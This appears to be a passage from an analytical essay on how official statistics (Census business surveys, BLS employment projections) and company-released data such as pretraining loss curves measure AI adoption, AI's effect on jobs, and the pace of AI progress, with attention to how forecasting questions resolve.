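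A match between national totals can also hide large errors by individual firms. If 20 firms in 100 plan to use AI and 21 later do, the plans look almost perfectly accurate, even if only 12 of the 20 went ahead and nine others adopted AI without planning to. The Census Bureau could check this, since it surveys the same firm every twelve weeks for a year. Firms' answers about their plans are an early sign of AI use if most firms follow them; otherwise, the totals may have matched partly by luck.

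Highfill and Samuels also tested whether the reasons firms gave for adopting AI from 2016 to 2018 predicted later changes in their industries' production data. Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where more firms wanted to automate work, industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other firms, but labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The AI of 2016 was very different from today's, and whole industries are a coarse unit of analysis. Still, the result is a reason not to convert firms' plans to automate directly into a number of lost jobs.

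### The official ten-year projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its own ten-year outlook every year. The latest, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that total US employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, after growing 10.9 percent in the previous decade. AI contributes to both the projected gains and the projected losses. The bureau expects data processing and hosting firms to add 120,400 jobs, partly because of demand for computing, and office and administrative occupations to lose 752,100, partly because of automation.

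The projected employment total cannot show whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because the bureau assumes full employment in the final year. It projects how many people will want to work, subtracts the number who would normally be between jobs, and divides the rest among industries and occupations. If AI made every industry 20 percent more productive, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same.

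AI can change the projections only by affecting some industries or occupations more than others. The bureau's methods could handle different rates of productivity growth in different industries, but it has no data for estimating those rates. It therefore assumes that technology will advance as it has in the past, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. Better official data on AI's effect on productivity in each industry would directly improve this forecast.

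For individual occupations, the bureau's analysts do make adjustments. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain how. The analysts look for evidence of the direction and size of a technology's effect on employment, and usually change the projection only if both are clear. They also weigh growing demand against the labour saved:

- Insurance companies can use AI to estimate damage from photographs, so the analysts projected a 4.4 percent fall in claims adjusters from 2023 to 2033.
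- AI speeds up document review, so they projected growth of only 1.2 percent for paralegals, against 4.0 percent for all occupations.
- AI also writes code, but they expected demand for software to outweigh this and projected 17.9 percent more software developers.
- Automated advisers compete with personal financial advisers, but mostly for younger customers. The analysts projected 17.1 percent growth because the population is ageing.

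A year later, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) gave slightly lower figures for two of these occupations, a 5.1 percent fall for claims adjusters and growth of 0.2 percent for paralegals. These lower figures don't by themselves indicate a darker view of AI, because the outlook for both occupations had hardly changed relative to other jobs. The bureau had also lowered its growth projection for all occupations, from 4.0 to 3.1 percent. Claims adjusters went from 8.4 to 8.2 points below that total, and paralegals from 2.8 to 2.9 points below it. The projected loss of office jobs was also nearly the same in the 2024–34 projections (761,900) as in the latest ones, despite another year of rapid progress in AI.

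Machovec and colleagues defend this caution with two past decisions. In the 2010s the bureau chose not to lower its projections for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles, and the number of drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The bureau also foresaw that digital cameras would reduce the number of people who develop photographs, before any fall appeared in the data. It projected a decline of 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, to about 66,000 workers, but the number fell by 67 percent, to 28,800. The loss was nearly three times as large as projected, even though the bureau considered the technology's path clear.

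An abrupt change would also take a long time to reach the projections. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of the jobs in an occupation in the autumn of 2027. The occupational survey of employers would first record the fall in its figures for May 2028, which would come out around May 2029. Those figures would show only part of the fall, because the survey combines three years of answers. No one could show before 2035 that the latest projections were wrong about a particular year, because the bureau does not make projections for the years before then.

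The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main argument is that employers have usually taken longer to reorganise around a new technology than technologists expected. This is a fair summary of the past and a sensible starting point, but applying it to AI is an assumption that the projections cannot test. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes the figures as what would happen under specific assumptions, so a forecaster can use them as a baseline for a world in which technology changes at its usual pace. If office employment falls much faster than the baseline, AI is one possible reason, but the difference does not measure AI's effect, because the baseline already includes some expected AI losses and can be wrong for many other reasons.

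### Questions that an official figure can settle

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, question writers specify in advance how their questions will resolve. They could not do this for "Will AI eliminate a million US jobs by 2028?", because no agency publishes the number of jobs there would have been without AI. A question about employment in exposed occupations can work, but the writer has to fix the list of occupations. If the question referred only to the bureau's "very high" exposure category and the bureau later moved some growing occupations out of it, employment in the category would fall without anyone losing a job.

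Even a simple forecasting question about the share of firms using AI can resolve misleadingly or not at all. Suppose that in June 2025 someone had asked whether the last BTOS of the year would show more than 15 percent of firms using AI. The rate was 10 percent in September under the old wording, so the answer looked likely to be no. The new wording raised the rate above 17 percent from November, so the question would have resolved yes although firms had changed little. A question about the last two weeks of October 2025 would have had no answer, because the government shutdown left a gap in the series. A rule to use the next available figure would have selected one collected under the new wording.

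Revisions can also change the answer to a forecast question. The first estimate for August 2026 was that US employers had added 162,000 jobs. A question asking whether they would add at least 150,000 would resolve yes on that figure, but a later downward revision of just over 12,000 would change the answer to no. The correction for the year to March 2025 was equivalent to about 75,000 jobs a month. A question can use either the first or the revised figure, as long as it specifies which.

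This question avoids most of these problems: "Over the last six BTOS collection periods that end in 2027, will the average share of US businesses reporting AI use be at least 35 percent?" It needs four rules.

- The share is the national one for all businesses with employees, counting each firm equally and keeping "do not know" answers in the denominator, as the Census Bureau first publishes it.
- If the bureau has published only four or five of the six figures by 29 February 2028, the average of those decides. With fewer than four, the question is void.
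- If the bureau changes which uses of AI count, the question uses any figures the bureau publishes under the old wording for the same periods. If there are none, the question is void.
- A new name for AI or new examples in the survey question do not void it.

Six consecutive periods cover all the survey's panels. The last rule allows a small error, since the switch to "Super Intelligence" seems to have lowered the rate by less than a point. The rate could end up on either side of the threshold. It rose by nearly 8 points in the year after the new wording came in, and another rise of that size would take it from 25 percent to about 33 percent by late 2027. From August to October 2026 it rose by about half a point per survey, and at that pace it would reach about 38 percent by then.

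The answer would be available in January 2028, a few weeks after the period ends. It would cover only the number of firms using AI, so a forecaster interested in jobs would need a second question. The forecaster could ask whether total employment in the 206 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rated "very high" in August 2026 will be lower in May 2028 than in May 2026. That answer would probably not come until the spring of 2029.

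### What forecasters of rapid progress relied on in 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

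Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent. They also extrapolated from AI company employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, from an Anthropic graph of how far the company has automated its research tasks, and from an index that combines many capability tests. None of these main inputs is an official statistic.

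OpenAI published another kind of evidence that month, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, kept out of training. An outside agency does not have that code or the unreleased models.

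OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers, among other things, how much its staff use AI agents, what the agents cost relative to staff, and how many experiments researchers run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing the code that runs models for users. Producing such a figure means choosing tasks and judging results, which is closer to testing a product than to surveying a business.

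Confidentiality would be an obstacle even if an agency could do the work. Most of these figures describe one named company, and a statistical agency could not publish them without its consent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the loss gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI decided that shared safety standards were worth giving competitors that information. On 4 December Anthropic released its own curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer writes that labs rarely share this kind of data.

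The timetable would be a problem too. An agency with a nine-month delay would not have published its figures for February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, until November. Forecasters also change their measures faster than an agency can settle a definition. The AI Futures Project originally relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers, and by November METR's estimate of overall progress mattered most. A series begun in 2024 to serve these forecasters might have measured something they no longer relied on. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

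The company data are open to dispute. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation for the break in OpenAI's loss: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a similar objection about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor in late 2025, which could be the same one-off gain arriving later. If either explanation is right, it would be risky to extrapolate the recent pace into 2027.

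Statistical methods could help with this dispute more than with the forecasts. An agency could ask every large developer the same questions each quarter, for example how many chip-hours it used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. Analysts could then see whether the speed-ups followed a change in how developers used their computers. Company revenue, one of the August inputs, is already a standard survey item. Disclosure control would prevent the agency from publishing each company's answers, but the agency could let approved researchers analyse them in a secure system, as it does with other confidential business data.
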